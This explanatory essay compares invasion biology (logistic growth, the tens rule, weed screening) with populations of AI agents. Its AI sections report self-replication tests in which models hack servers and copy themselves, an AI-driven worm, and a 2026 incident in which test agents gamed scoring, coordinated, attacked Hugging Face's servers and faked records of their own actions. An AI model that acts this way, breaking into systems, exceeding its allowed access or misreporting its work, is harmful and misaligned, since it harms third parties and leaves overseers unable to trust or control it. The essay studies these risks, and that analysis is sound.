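# What invasion biology predicts about newly introduced competitors, and what carries over to AI agents

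## What is a biological invasion, and why compare AI agents to one?

A biological invasion begins when people move a species outside its native range, and it continues if the species settles in the new place, multiplies and spreads. People move many species on purpose, as crops, livestock or garden plants, and others by accident, such as mosquitoes on aeroplanes and weed seeds in shipments of crop seed. Invasion biology is the branch of ecology that studies what happens after a species arrives. Its best-known cases include the brown tree snake, which eats the native birds and lizards of Guam, and kudzu, a vine that now covers trees across the southeastern United States.

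Some species from other continents overrun communities that have had thousands of years to adapt. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, calls this the invasion paradox, because natural selection should fit species to the place where they live and so give residents an advantage over newcomers. Within a single species, locals do have this advantage. In a classic 1940 study, botanists grew plants from several elevations side by side, and at each elevation the local plants outperformed the others.

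### From arrival to spread

An introduced species is one that people have moved, deliberately or accidentally, outside its native range. It becomes established when a population sustains itself by reproducing, without new arrivals. An introduced garden flower that dies out wherever gardeners stop planting it is not established, even if it grows in a million gardens.

Ecologists disagree about the third term, invasive. IPBES (2023), the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, reserves it for species that have established and spread with negative effects on nature. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* applies it to any species whose range increases dramatically after establishment. The geographic sense is more useful for a comparison with AI agents because it separates how far something has spread from what damage it does. An introduced species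 can also do both harm and good. In their 2026 review, *The impacts of biological invasions*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues describe two introduced fishes, the dusky and the marbled spinefoot, that have turned algal forests on Mediterranean reefs into bare rock. The same two fishes rank first in Cyprus's fisheries by volume and value.

According to *The spread of non‐native species*, ecologists have no widely accepted threshold even for "spread", so they tend to class a species only as spreading or not spreading.

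For years, most plant ecologists described invasion as a series of barriers that a species has to cross, while animal ecologists tended to describe it as a series of stages. In 2011 Blackburn and colleagues combined the two in a "unified framework", which *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* summarises. A species passes through transport, introduction, establishment and spread, and along the way it must cross barriers of geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal and local environment. An animal in a foreign zoo has crossed the geographic barrier but not the captivity barrier. The framework also covers species that fail and populations that boom and then collapse. It does not explain why one species crosses a barrier and another does not.

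Species drop out all along this route. Most arrivals never establish, according to Pearson, because the environment is too harsh or resident species keep them out. Others survive only in cities and other places that people have altered, and some form wild populations that have little effect beyond adding to the number of local species. BES-Net, a biodiversity network run by United Nations agencies, counts 37,000 introduced species, of which more than 3,500 pose serious risks. That share, a little under one in ten, probably overstates the danger of a typical arrival, because people rarely record species that arrive and die out, so such counts miss most of them.

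### How a population grows

For the numbers of a population after it arrives, the usual starting point is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population size and dN/dt is its rate of change. The growth rate r is births minus deaths, per member per unit of time, while the population is still very small. K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which a lack of food, space or some other resource stops further growth. The part in brackets is the share of that capacity still unused. It is close to 1 when the population is small and shrinks to 0 as N approaches K.

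With r = 0.5 a year and K = 1,000, a population of 10 gains about 5 members a year, one of 500 gains 125, and one of 950 gains about 24.

Growth is therefore slow, then fast, then slow again. Solving the equation for a starting population N₀ gives the curve itself:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀)e^(−rt))

With the numbers above, a population that starts at 10 takes a little over nine years to reach 500 and about six more to reach 950. *Multiple source locations and long-distance dispersal explain the rapid spread*, a paper on an introduced amphibian, notes that real invasions often roughly follow this S-shape.

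The equation leaves out arrivals from elsewhere, such as those brought by ships, and keeps the carrying capacity fixed. When r is positive, any population below the carrying capacity grows, so none dies out for being too small. Modellers often change this last feature. *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (2026) models regions that face the same invader, starting from r = 0.5 and K = 4. It compares plain logistic growth with a version that includes an Allee effect, in which the growth rate per member is lower when the population is small.

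### Where the evidence comes from

Some of the best data on arrivals come from records of deliberate releases. Nineteenth-century settlers in New Zealand and Australia set European birds free and often noted how many, where and when. Agencies that release insects to control weeds keep similar files. These records include failures, which people rarely record when a species arrives by accident. But the releases were not random. People picked birds they liked or thought hardy, brought more of those, and let them go where they expected them to do well, so it is hard to tell whether the number released, the species or the site decided the outcome.

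Experiments avoid this problem because the ecologist decides which species go into each plot or tank, and how many individuals. But most experiments cover small areas for a few seasons, and it would be irresponsible to release a dangerous species over a large area just to study it. Pearson also argues that a community's resistance to newcomers arises from several processes acting together, so an experiment that isolates one of them breaks up the combination it was meant to explain. Invasions that have already happened partly make up for these limits. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* treats them as "natural experiments" that run longer and over larger areas than most designed experiments can, although nobody controlled the conditions.

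Ecologists can trace a species' spread across a country over a century from dated specimens in museums and herbaria (collections of dried plants), because each label records where and when the plant was collected. But a species may have arrived before anyone collected it, and the number of specimens depends on how many people were collecting. A sudden rise in specimens around 1900 may mean that the plant was spreading, or that a keen botanist had moved to the district.

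A claim that rests on only one of these sources deserves some suspicion. AI agents are even harder to judge, because they have no equivalent of museum collections and the closest thing to a plot experiment is a test in a closed computing environment, usually with few agents and for a short time.

### From Elton to the 2026 reviews

In 1859, Charles Darwin used introduced species to show how fast organisms can multiply, and he took their success against native species as evidence that natural selection does not make natives perfect. The study of invasions became a separate field about a century later. Its founding text is *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, which the British ecologist Charles Elton published in 1958. Elton complained that he had few well-documented cases and had to work largely from anecdotes. Studies remained sparse until the 1990s, when databases of introduced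 plants and animals began to let researchers count cases rather than rely on anecdotes.

Invasion biology developed its hypotheses before its common frameworks, and this still shows in ecologists' debate over whether invasive species differ from natives in any way that matters. Pearson sees some truth on both sides, because most introduced species are much like the natives, but a few differ profoundly and cause most of the concern. We may therefore learn little about those few from a forecast about introduced species in general.

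The subject now has an official standing that Elton's book never had. IPBES lists invasive alien species ("alien" is the field's older word for introduced) among the five major direct drivers of change in nature, alongside changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation of organisms, climate change and pollution. *Biological invasions* (Richardson, Bacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of species with established alien populations at nearly 40,000, up from an earlier 37,000. Some of the rise may reflect better records and some of it new arrivals. The year's other large review, by Haubrock and colleagues, focuses on the difficulty ecologists still have in measuring impacts, comparing them between places, and explaining why the same species does great harm in one ecosystem and little in another.

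### Why AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and memory to work toward a goal over many steps. Agents already compete with one another and with people for computing power, money, accounts, work and attention. In 2026 several writers began to ask whether biology could help predict how that competition will go.

Evolutionary biologists contributed to the comparison. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in the open without such control. The comparison to an invasive species came from the headline of a TechRadar article, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. The article's text compares AI with bacteria and pests.

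In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, published in TIME on 1 September, Perrigo (2026) took the attack as a hint that an AI escape could be coming and suggested invasive species as a way to understand the risk.

The researchers Crawley and Tanaka followed in October with *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026). They start from the fact that agents can now work in very large numbers (OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 at once on a single mathematical problem), carry out real cyberattacks, and share what they discover. Such agents might steal account keys or take over other people's computers and use them to run more agents. Crawley and Tanaka see a precedent in cryptojacking, in which hackers secretly use other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. They adapt a standard population equation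 to the case and call the result a toy theory that is not meant for precise predictions.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the alarm is premature. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that the danger depends on selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. As long as people choose which systems to keep and copy, AI resembles a domesticated animal, and people can select for docility. He agrees that AI systems that bred and competed without supervision could be a grave danger. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even careful breeding can go wrong, because tests of a complex system's behaviour may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They add that AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in host computers.

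Invasion biology covers both welcome and harmful introductions. Rice, maize and wheat are introduced species across much of the world, and people are glad of them. People are glad of pigs too, until they escape and go feral and wreck vegetation in places such as northern Australia. The TIME comparison is to feral animals like these. An AI agent that a company starts, pays for and switches off is closer to the wheat, and most agents at work today are of that kind. A warning drawn from feral animals does not apply to them without further argument.

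The word "invasion" is itself disputed, as Carlyn Zwarenstein describes in Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk*. In 2025 some scientists argued in *Biological Reviews* that human migration and biological invasions have parallels worth exploring. Others replied in *BioScience* that the comparison is scientifically flawed and invites political misuse. In 2018 Cynthia Taylor and Bryan Dewsbury had already warned that invasion metaphors blur facts with values and encourage militaristic responses to the species concerned. *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science* proposes the plainer "non-native" and "established non-native" as standard terms.

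The objection about migrants does not apply to AI agents, since nobody is comparing groups of people, but the objection about military language does. Calling an agent an invader suggests that it does harm and that someone should fight it, before anyone has shown either. Zwarenstein also argues that an analogy weakens a science when it rests on irrelevant features. Rapid spread alone is such a feature, since rumours and phone models also spread quickly, for reasons that have little in common with those of the zebra mussel.

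A pattern from invasion biology should therefore meet two conditions before anyone applies it to AI agents. The mechanism that produces the pattern in organisms must also exist for agents, and there must be evidence beyond a model or thought experiment that it operates. The second condition is easy to overlook. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a similar demand of the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, which they find useful but hard to apply in governance until someone translates it into measurable thresholds.

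The logistic equation is a fair first case, and its growth term depends on existing members producing new ones. Suppose a company wins a contract and doubles its agents from 1,000 to 2,000, then doubles them again the next month. On a chart this looks like the early part of an invasion, but the agents didn't produce the new ones, and the growth would stop when the company stopped paying. The answer to the first question is therefore no for these agents. It could be yes for agents that get their own computing power and use it to start more agents, and the next step would then be to look at the evidence.

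## In what sense do AI agents form a population?

An ecologist can tell whether zebra mussels are multiplying in a lake by counting them. Each mussel is a separate animal, it came from other zebra mussels, and once dead it stays dead. Growth rate and carrying capacity depend on this kind of count. With AI agents, someone first has to decide what to count. When a coding agent divides its work among forty helpers, the population jumps from one to forty-one in seconds if we count running programs, but stays at one if we count only agents that act on their own.

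### Members, births and deaths

Biologists had to decide what counts as one individual long before computers existed. Quaking aspens send up new stems from their roots, and one stand in Utah has roughly 47,000 stems with a single root system and a single set of genes. A forester would count 47,000 trees there, while a geneticist would count one organism. Ecologists who study ants usually count colonies rather than workers, because a lone worker cannot found a new colony.

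Crawley and Tanaka make much the same choice as the ant ecologists. They count an active AI system, together with its model, tools, memory and resource budget, as one unit if it can help to add more units. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. Machines, processes and calls to a model don't count as units. Copying a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine what it does) or taking over a computer adds a unit only if it results in another working system that can help to add more. An ecologist similarly counts the seedlings that grow up to flower and ignores the seeds.

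The table extends their definitions to the other things that ecology takes for granted.

| In ecology | For AI agents | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Member | One active AI system with its model, tools, memory and budget | One unit may need many machines, and many units may share one |
| Birth | Another system starts to take part and can help to add more | The newcomer may be an agent that was already running |
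| Death | A unit runs out of budget, loses access or gets shut down | Anyone who has the saved files can start it again |
| Inheritance | The weights, prompts and memory files with which a new unit starts | A unit can edit its files before it passes them on |
| Limiting resource | Computing power, or the money and accounts that buy it | For most agents, the limit is what an operator will pay |

The birth row is the weakest. Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system that is already running as an addition once it joins the group, which no ecologist would call a birth. Recruitment is closer to infection. A disease spreads through existing hosts, so the number of hosts limits it, and more infections do not mean more people. Likewise, a group that grows by recruiting agents does not increase the total number of agents.

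Inheritance also works differently. Copied weights are identical to the original, so a population of copies has no variation in its "genes". It can still spread, as Japanese knotweed seems to have done across much of Britain as a single clone. But an agent's prompts and memory files hold what it has learned, and a copy that receives them starts with that experience. An animal's genes do not pass on what it has learned in this way. Crawley and Tanaka leave out this kind of inherited change by holding the population's mix of models and tools fixed.

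With births and deaths defined, they can write a growth rate for units that work independently. Let τ be the average time that one attempt to add units takes, q the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ the average number of units that a success adds, and μ the fraction of existing units that drop out in the same time. Then

r = (κq − μ)/τ

and the population grows if q is larger than μ/κ. (When units collaborate, q can rise with their number, which is where the authors' population threshold comes from.) Their equation has no counterpart to the bracket that slows growth in the logistic equation. They assume that computing power, credentials and systems to recruit do not run short over the range they model, and they note that κ should depend on population size if any of these becomes scarce.

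### Cultivated, casual and naturalised

Botanists distinguish cultivated plants, which someone planted, from naturalised, or established, plants, which sustain themselves in the wild. Between the two are casuals, such as the sunflowers that sprout under British bird feeders. Casuals come up without being planted and may even set seed, but they die out unless new seed keeps arriving.

In 1882, researchers at Rothamsted in England left part of a wheat field unharvested to see what would happen. Within four years only a few stunted wheat plants remained among the weeds. Wheat is one of the most abundant plants on Earth, and almost all of it grows because people sow it.

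Nearly all deployed AI agents last only as long as someone pays for them, so they form an operator-maintained population, not a self-sustaining one. For the population to be self-sustaining, its agents would have to obtain their own resources and add new units at least as fast as existing ones disappear.

Agents could reproduce by copying a model's weights onto machines they had rented or broken into, and starting new agents there. Open-weight models make this easier because anyone can download them. An agent that runs on a closed model would first have to get the weights out of the company that owns them. The files are also large. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese open-weight model that appears in several of the tests described below, take up about 119 gigabytes. Running the model requires two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent.

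An agent can copy itself with far less data if it leaves the model where it is. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents that became popular in early 2026, stores what is specific to each agent (its instructions, persona and notes) in a few text files. The files total around 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of those weights. An agent can make a second agent by copying the files to another server, installing OpenClaw there and paying a provider for the use of a model. Some writers call agents that copy themselves this way personality self-replicators.

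These agents are small because they rely on a provider to run the model. Every step a copy takes costs money, and the provider can close its account, so it depends on the provider somewhat as mistletoe depends on a tree. It can move to another provider, or to an open-weight model if it finds a machine to run one, but it still has to get the resources it needs, honestly or otherwise. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* includes an early case of an agent taking resources it hadn't been given. In December 2025, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That is a long way from a population, since the agent made no copies of itself.

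### Tests of self-copying

Every living rat descends from rats that bred, so ecologists can take for granted that rats will try to breed. AI models have no such ancestry, so whether they can copy themselves and whether they would try are separate questions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and reviews the evidence on both. In one 2025 experiment, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a cluster of computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Whether models try seems to depend heavily on the situation, and most recent work measures ability rather than inclination.

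RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI published in 2025, splits the ability to self-replicate into parts. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting them up on a new computer, and staying there. In population terms, the first three together amount to a birth, and the fourth delays a death. The five leading models tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they managed many of the components. Given ten tries at a task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better than even odds of at least one success in 15 of the 20 families. AISI found the models good at obtaining computing power but weaker at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. It also warned that a model that passed every component might still fail to combine them.

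Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence of steps a year later. They told an agent to break into a server with a weakness they had planted, install a working copy of a model and its software there, and start it. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse the task, or 19%. It refused in another 77 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 7%. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%, on a single GPU. The researchers also started that model once, with one prompt, on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each through a different weakness, before the researchers stopped it.

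Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 81% drew the most attention. Less than a year earlier, its predecessor Opus 4 had reached 6%. Casanova-Mazet, one of the outside experts whom Live Science consulted, called this increase the new part of the result, which is fair as a measure of skill at breaking in and installing software. But Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than itself, because the researchers could not give it its own weights. Qwen's own success rate on the same target was 19%. Because Opus produced only Qwen agents, which were less successful at replicating, it did not start a population, and the 81% should not be used as a reproduction rate in a growth equation.

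Even the 19% overstates the birth rate in Crawley and Tanaka's sense, because a run counted as a success once the new copy answered requests, whether or not that copy could make another. In a stricter version of the test, the agent also had to launch its successor against the next target, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did this in 2 of 32 runs, about 6%.

Even a 6% success rate per attempt may be dangerous. If each success adds one copy, the population holds steady when 6% of copies drop out per attempt, meaning that the average copy lasts about sixteen attempts. Air and colleagues put a single replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so sixteen attempts would take about 8 to 16 hours if failures take about as long as successes. They also cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion, so on those numbers the copies would multiply.

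The calculation depends on a steady supply of suitable targets, and here the experiment is least realistic. Each server had one easy weakness and no defences, and stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. The agents also knew which server to attack. Outside the laboratory they would have to find vulnerable machines with large GPUs, and few servers on the internet have them. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. So q for a real population is unknown and could be close to zero.

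Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, came closer to a population in the ecological sense, because they let copies spread for a week. They built a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) around an open-weight model that runs on one GPU. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small household or office devices, which they had seeded with common weaknesses. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. It spread for up to seven generations and used three weaknesses made public after the model's training ended.

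Many of the 33 machines could not run a model. A copy on one of those sent its questions to a model on a machine that could, so it was more like an aspen stem than a new tree, and it would be useless without at least one such connection. The number of infected machines is therefore higher than the number of independent members. The spread also had to level off at 33 machines, and the researchers had filled the network with security holes. The result is good evidence that copies of copies keep working, but weaker evidence of how fast a population would grow elsewhere.

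In both experiments the model needed a GPU server, which sets a low limit on the population. The carrying capacity for such agents is roughly the number of reachable, badly protected machines that can run the model, so a smaller model raises it. This is why Anthropic's study of cheap devices attracted attention. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models could be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the single steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small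 models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all 8 simulated Android devices in 4 of the study's 5 trials. The testers had left those devices without a normal protection, and they call the result an upper bound. They also bought 15 television boxes at about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across all of them at 0.39 tokens a second, or perhaps a thousand words an hour. By Crawley and Tanaka's definition, those 15 boxes can hold only one unit, and a second unit would need 15 more.

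That slowness shows up in the doubling time, which Zhou and Freeman estimate in days. If it were three days, a single replicator would have about a thousand descendants after a month, provided that none were lost and devices did not run out. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which contained no AI, reached hundreds of thousands of machines within days. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems. But a model can work out for itself how to attack an unfamiliar device, whereas WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks that patches could stop. On whether such a replicator already exists, Saxton quotes the study: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

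### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known unplanned gathering of AI agents formed in July 2026 and grew from one member to about 1,200 in five days, without any agent needing to copy itself. On 8 July OpenAI began running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible by accident, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages, and that evening one agent began to use the store as a message board.

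METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents were on the board within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and had sent over 70,000 messages and files. These counts are approximate. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, and those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the incident.

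The growth had two sources, neither of them reproduction. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, as a ship brings more colonists. Agents that were already running also found the board and joined it. The 1,200 were still at most about 6% of the agents launched, assuming that "tens of thousands" means 20,000 or more.

On the board, agents took on work from one another. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active and appointed some long-running agents as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks but would give the group information. METR's account suggests that the agents did not form a single unit like an ant colony, because there were several coordinators and agents sometimes came into conflict. A count of 1,200 units therefore seems about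 right.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an effort to learn how the test was scored. On 11 July, after one agent had found a way into the company's systems, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. In all, about 700 agents did. Recruitment this fast resembles the spread of a rumour more than the population growth described by the logistic equation.

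According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran in OpenAI's test environment and executed commands from there on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They also used a container (a walled-off software environment) that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, mostly as a relay, and stored files in another company's user account. So the agents acted on other people's computers, but the models behind them stayed on OpenAI's. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack lost all the main coordinators that METR had identified. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and shut down the main model's family over the following days.

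By the Rothamsted test, this was at best a population of casuals. It formed without anyone deliberately establishing it, but it depended throughout on agents that OpenAI launched and paid for.

Later agents did use what earlier agents had left behind, though. Agents had used a message board in May, and on 5 July OpenAI took the compromised package store offline. Three days later agents built a new board by a different method, and OpenAI notes that their model had trained while the earlier board existed. On 19 July agents running on a different model found keys and code from earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Biologists call this kind of legacy ecological inheritance, as when beavers leave their young a dam as well as genes. Here the keys and code passed to agents running on a different model, as if a dam had passed to another species. A count of running agents would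 not have included this material, because it sat in storage whether or not any agent was using it.

TIME called the agents "rogue" in its headline about the incident. One objection to the word is that OpenAI described their actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test. OpenAI had also switched off the usual safeguards for the test, and the agents were trying to get a good score rather than gain freedom. Boudry's argument that people still decide which systems to run and copy also holds here. In support of the word, METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked records of the agents' own actions.

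Both sides have a point, because "rogue" can mean that an agent acts against its instructions or that it no longer depends on its owner. The Hugging Face agents acted against their instructions but never came close to independence from their owner. The Toronto worm did what its makers had built it to do, but it did not depend on them for computing power, which it drew from machines it had taken over.

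## Which introduced species spread, and can they be picked out in advance?

Nobody has yet found a self-sustaining population of AI agents outside a test, so we can't estimate from past cases how often a new kind of agent would produce one. The record for introduced plants and animals is long, and quarantine officers have to act on it. When a nursery applies to import a new shrub, an officer has to judge whether it is likely to spread as kudzu did.

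### The tens rule

In 1996 the British ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the tens rule. Under this rule, about one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, about one in ten of those establishes, and about one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. If gardeners import 1,000 plant species, 100 should turn up outside gardens, 10 should establish and 1 should become a pest. Williamson accepted any rate from 5% to 20% as fitting the rule.

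The rule was easy to remember and required no knowledge of the species. It spread into popular books and an exhibition at the botanic garden in Potsdam. Biologists also used it for genetically modified organisms, an early case of applying statistics about introduced species to something people had designed.

The 10% figure expressed a hunch that most species fail, and nobody derived it from a model, according to *Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek, 2018), a chapter of Jeschke and Heger's *Invasion Biology*. The chapter collects 102 tests of the rule from 65 publications, and most of the success rates were far higher than 10%. More than 40% of the species that reached the wild established, and more than 30% of the established species went on to spread. With all the steps pooled, the average chance of passing a step was 24% for plants, 23% for invertebrates and 51% for vertebrates.

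Vertebrates had already seemed to be an exception to the tens rule. Among the freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people moved between Europe and North America, about half of the introduced species established and about half of those spread, or one in four overall, compared with the one in a hundred that the rule predicts. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, compared introductions worldwide and found that both groups succeeded much more often than the rule predicts.

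The figures for harm are less reliable. Jeschke and Pyšek found that about 25% of established species did significant damage, as did about 16% of introduced species, compared with the 1% the rule predicts. These two figures are inconsistent, because if 40% of introduced species establish and 25% of those do damage, only 10% of introduced species do damage. The figures come from different sets of species and from few tests. Eight tests of introduced plants gave an average of 6%, and three tests of invertebrates gave 15%. Researchers also defined damage differently.

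Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley used distribution data on more than 12,000 plant species to work out what share of established plants do harm. The share is roughly 20%, according to *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from NE CASC, the research centre in the northeastern United States to which both belong. It ranges from 7.2% in some mainland areas to 33% on some tropical islands. It also depends on the size of the area, averaging 17% for countries and 25% for continents. The average in the northeastern states and nearby Canadian provinces is 11.1%, so the tens rule roughly holds there. NE CASC advises risk assessors to start from a figure that suits the size, climate and isolation of their own region.

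In a survey of more than 350 experts, the tens rule was still the seventh best known of 33 hypotheses about invasions. Jeschke and Pyšek call it a sort of "zombie idea", one that persists despite repeated evidence against it. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) had already placed it among the weaker of six leading hypotheses. Jeschke and Pyšek suggest replacing it with rates of 50% per step for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms, but they admit that these numbers have no theoretical basis either.

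### The missing failures

The success rate of introduced species is hard to measure because many failed introductions go unrecorded. Suppose that 100 foreign plant species escape from a country's gardens, and that 10 establish while 90 die out within a few years. Botanists keep finding the 10 and list them in the national flora, but they have a pressed specimen or a notebook entry for perhaps 20 of the other 90. A researcher who works from these records will calculate a success rate of 33% (10 of 30), when the true rate is 10%.

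Some of the gap between the tens rule and the later tests may therefore be an illusion. Not all of it can be, because the rates are highest for vertebrates, and failures are best known for mammals and birds, which people released on purpose and wrote about.

Vercken, Vincent and colleagues (2013), in *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, give establishment rates of about 10% for weeds, and up to 30% for releases in conservation programmes and for insects released against pests. Most planned releases therefore fail even though people choose the species and the site. Vercken and colleagues attribute this largely to genetic and demographic weaknesses in the founding populations, such as inbreeding. Success rates can also depend on whether researchers count releases or species. If a bird species fails to establish in four releases and succeeds in the fifth, the success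 rate is 20% by release but 100% by species.

The fraction also grows with time and area. Thirty years after a survey, some of the species that had failed will have arrived again and established. A species introduced to both Liechtenstein and the United States is more likely to find a suitable home somewhere in the United States because the country is larger. The tens rule did not specify a time span or an area, so it was never clear which count should come to 10%.

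### What successful invaders have in common

An average rate is little help to a quarantine officer who has to decide whether to admit a particular shrub. Ecologists have spent decades looking for features that distinguish the species that succeed from those that fail. Across 24 studies of six groups of animals, only three features were consistently associated with establishment: a similar climate or habitat in the old and new ranges, success in establishing elsewhere, and the number of individuals that arrive.

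Earlier studies of plants and birds had found similar patterns. In 2001, Kolar and Lodge's *Progress in invasion biology* reviewed the few groups that had been analyzed statistically. Birds were more likely to establish when people released more of them and released them more often. Plants were more likely to become invasive if they had invaded before and could reproduce vegetatively, for example from pieces of stem or root.

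Climate limits where an introduced species can spread. A palm that dies in frost, for example, will not spread across Norway. But a suitable climate does not mean that a species will spread. *Pine invasions* covers 12 pine species that foresters have planted around the world. These species are highly invasive in some places, but in others they have shed seed for decades without invading. Climate predicted where the pines invaded, but something other than climate caused them to fail elsewhere.

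A history of invading elsewhere helps predict whether a species will invade again, though it doesn't explain how the species spreads. It reflects the combined effects of growth, seeds, hardiness and luck, much as a driver's past accidents reflect things an insurer cannot observe. A species that nobody has moved before has no such history, so this method cannot predict its first invasion. Species that people have moved many times have also had more chances to become invasive somewhere, so the number of introductions accounts for part of the link between past and future invasions.

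A species that has succeeded in one place can still fail in another. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* covers releases of songbirds and their relatives at nine sites in New Zealand, Australia and the United States. Nine of the species released in the United States succeeded at some sites and failed at others, and 18 of their 21 failures were at American sites. Starlings were already thriving in New Zealand when people released 35 pairs around Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892. The Portland birds died out, though a release in New York at about the same time succeeded. The first accepted record of the species in Oregon dates from 1943, and starlings now live all over the United States.

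Biological traits have a poorer record than the predictors above. Ecologists have at various times proposed that good invaders are short-lived or long-lived, and small or large. In field plots and gardens, invasive plants do tend to grow faster, get bigger and produce more offspring than non-invasive ones. But the difference disappears when they are compared with native plants that are invasive elsewhere. This suggests that these traits are typical of vigorous plants in general, whether or not people have moved them.

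An average difference between groups may also be too small to classify individual cases. Men are taller than women on average, but knowing that someone is 170 centimetres tall is not enough to tell their sex reliably.

One of the better-supported traits is phenotypic plasticity, the ability of the same genes to produce different bodies or behaviour in different conditions. Jeschke and Heger's book includes a review of 115 tests of whether invasive species are more plastic, and most of the tests support the idea. But support was significantly lower in field and enclosure experiments than in observational studies, and most of the tests concern land plants.

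Mammals that breed prolifically are more likely to establish and to spread, but people are also much more likely to introduce them. Comparing successful invaders with mammals in general would therefore overstate how much prolific breeding helps a species invade.

### Screening plants at the border

Australia has applied these findings since 1997 in its Weed Risk Assessment, a questionnaire about each new plant proposed for import. Its 49 questions cover things like climate, whether the plant has been a weed elsewhere, whether its close relatives are weeds, and how it reproduces and disperses. Each answer adds or subtracts points. Officials accept a plant that scores below 1, reject one that scores above 6 and study the rest further.

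When its developers tried the system on 370 plants of known behaviour, it rejected or held back every serious weed and rejected only 7% of the harmless plants. In later tests in other parts of the world, it caught about 90% of the major invaders. These tests slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the system gives a plant points for already being a notorious weed in many countries.

There is a more serious objection, which Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune, who worked on weeds in Australia, raised in 1999. Most imported plants are harmless, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than true ones. Let b be the share of imports that are harmful (the base rate), s the share of harmful species that the screen catches, and f the share of harmless species that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged species that are really harmful is then

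sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose 2% of introduced species are harmful, and a screen catches 90% of those but also flags 15% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 species, 20 are harmful and the screen catches 18 of them. It also flags 147 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of the 165 flagged species, or about 11%, are harmful.

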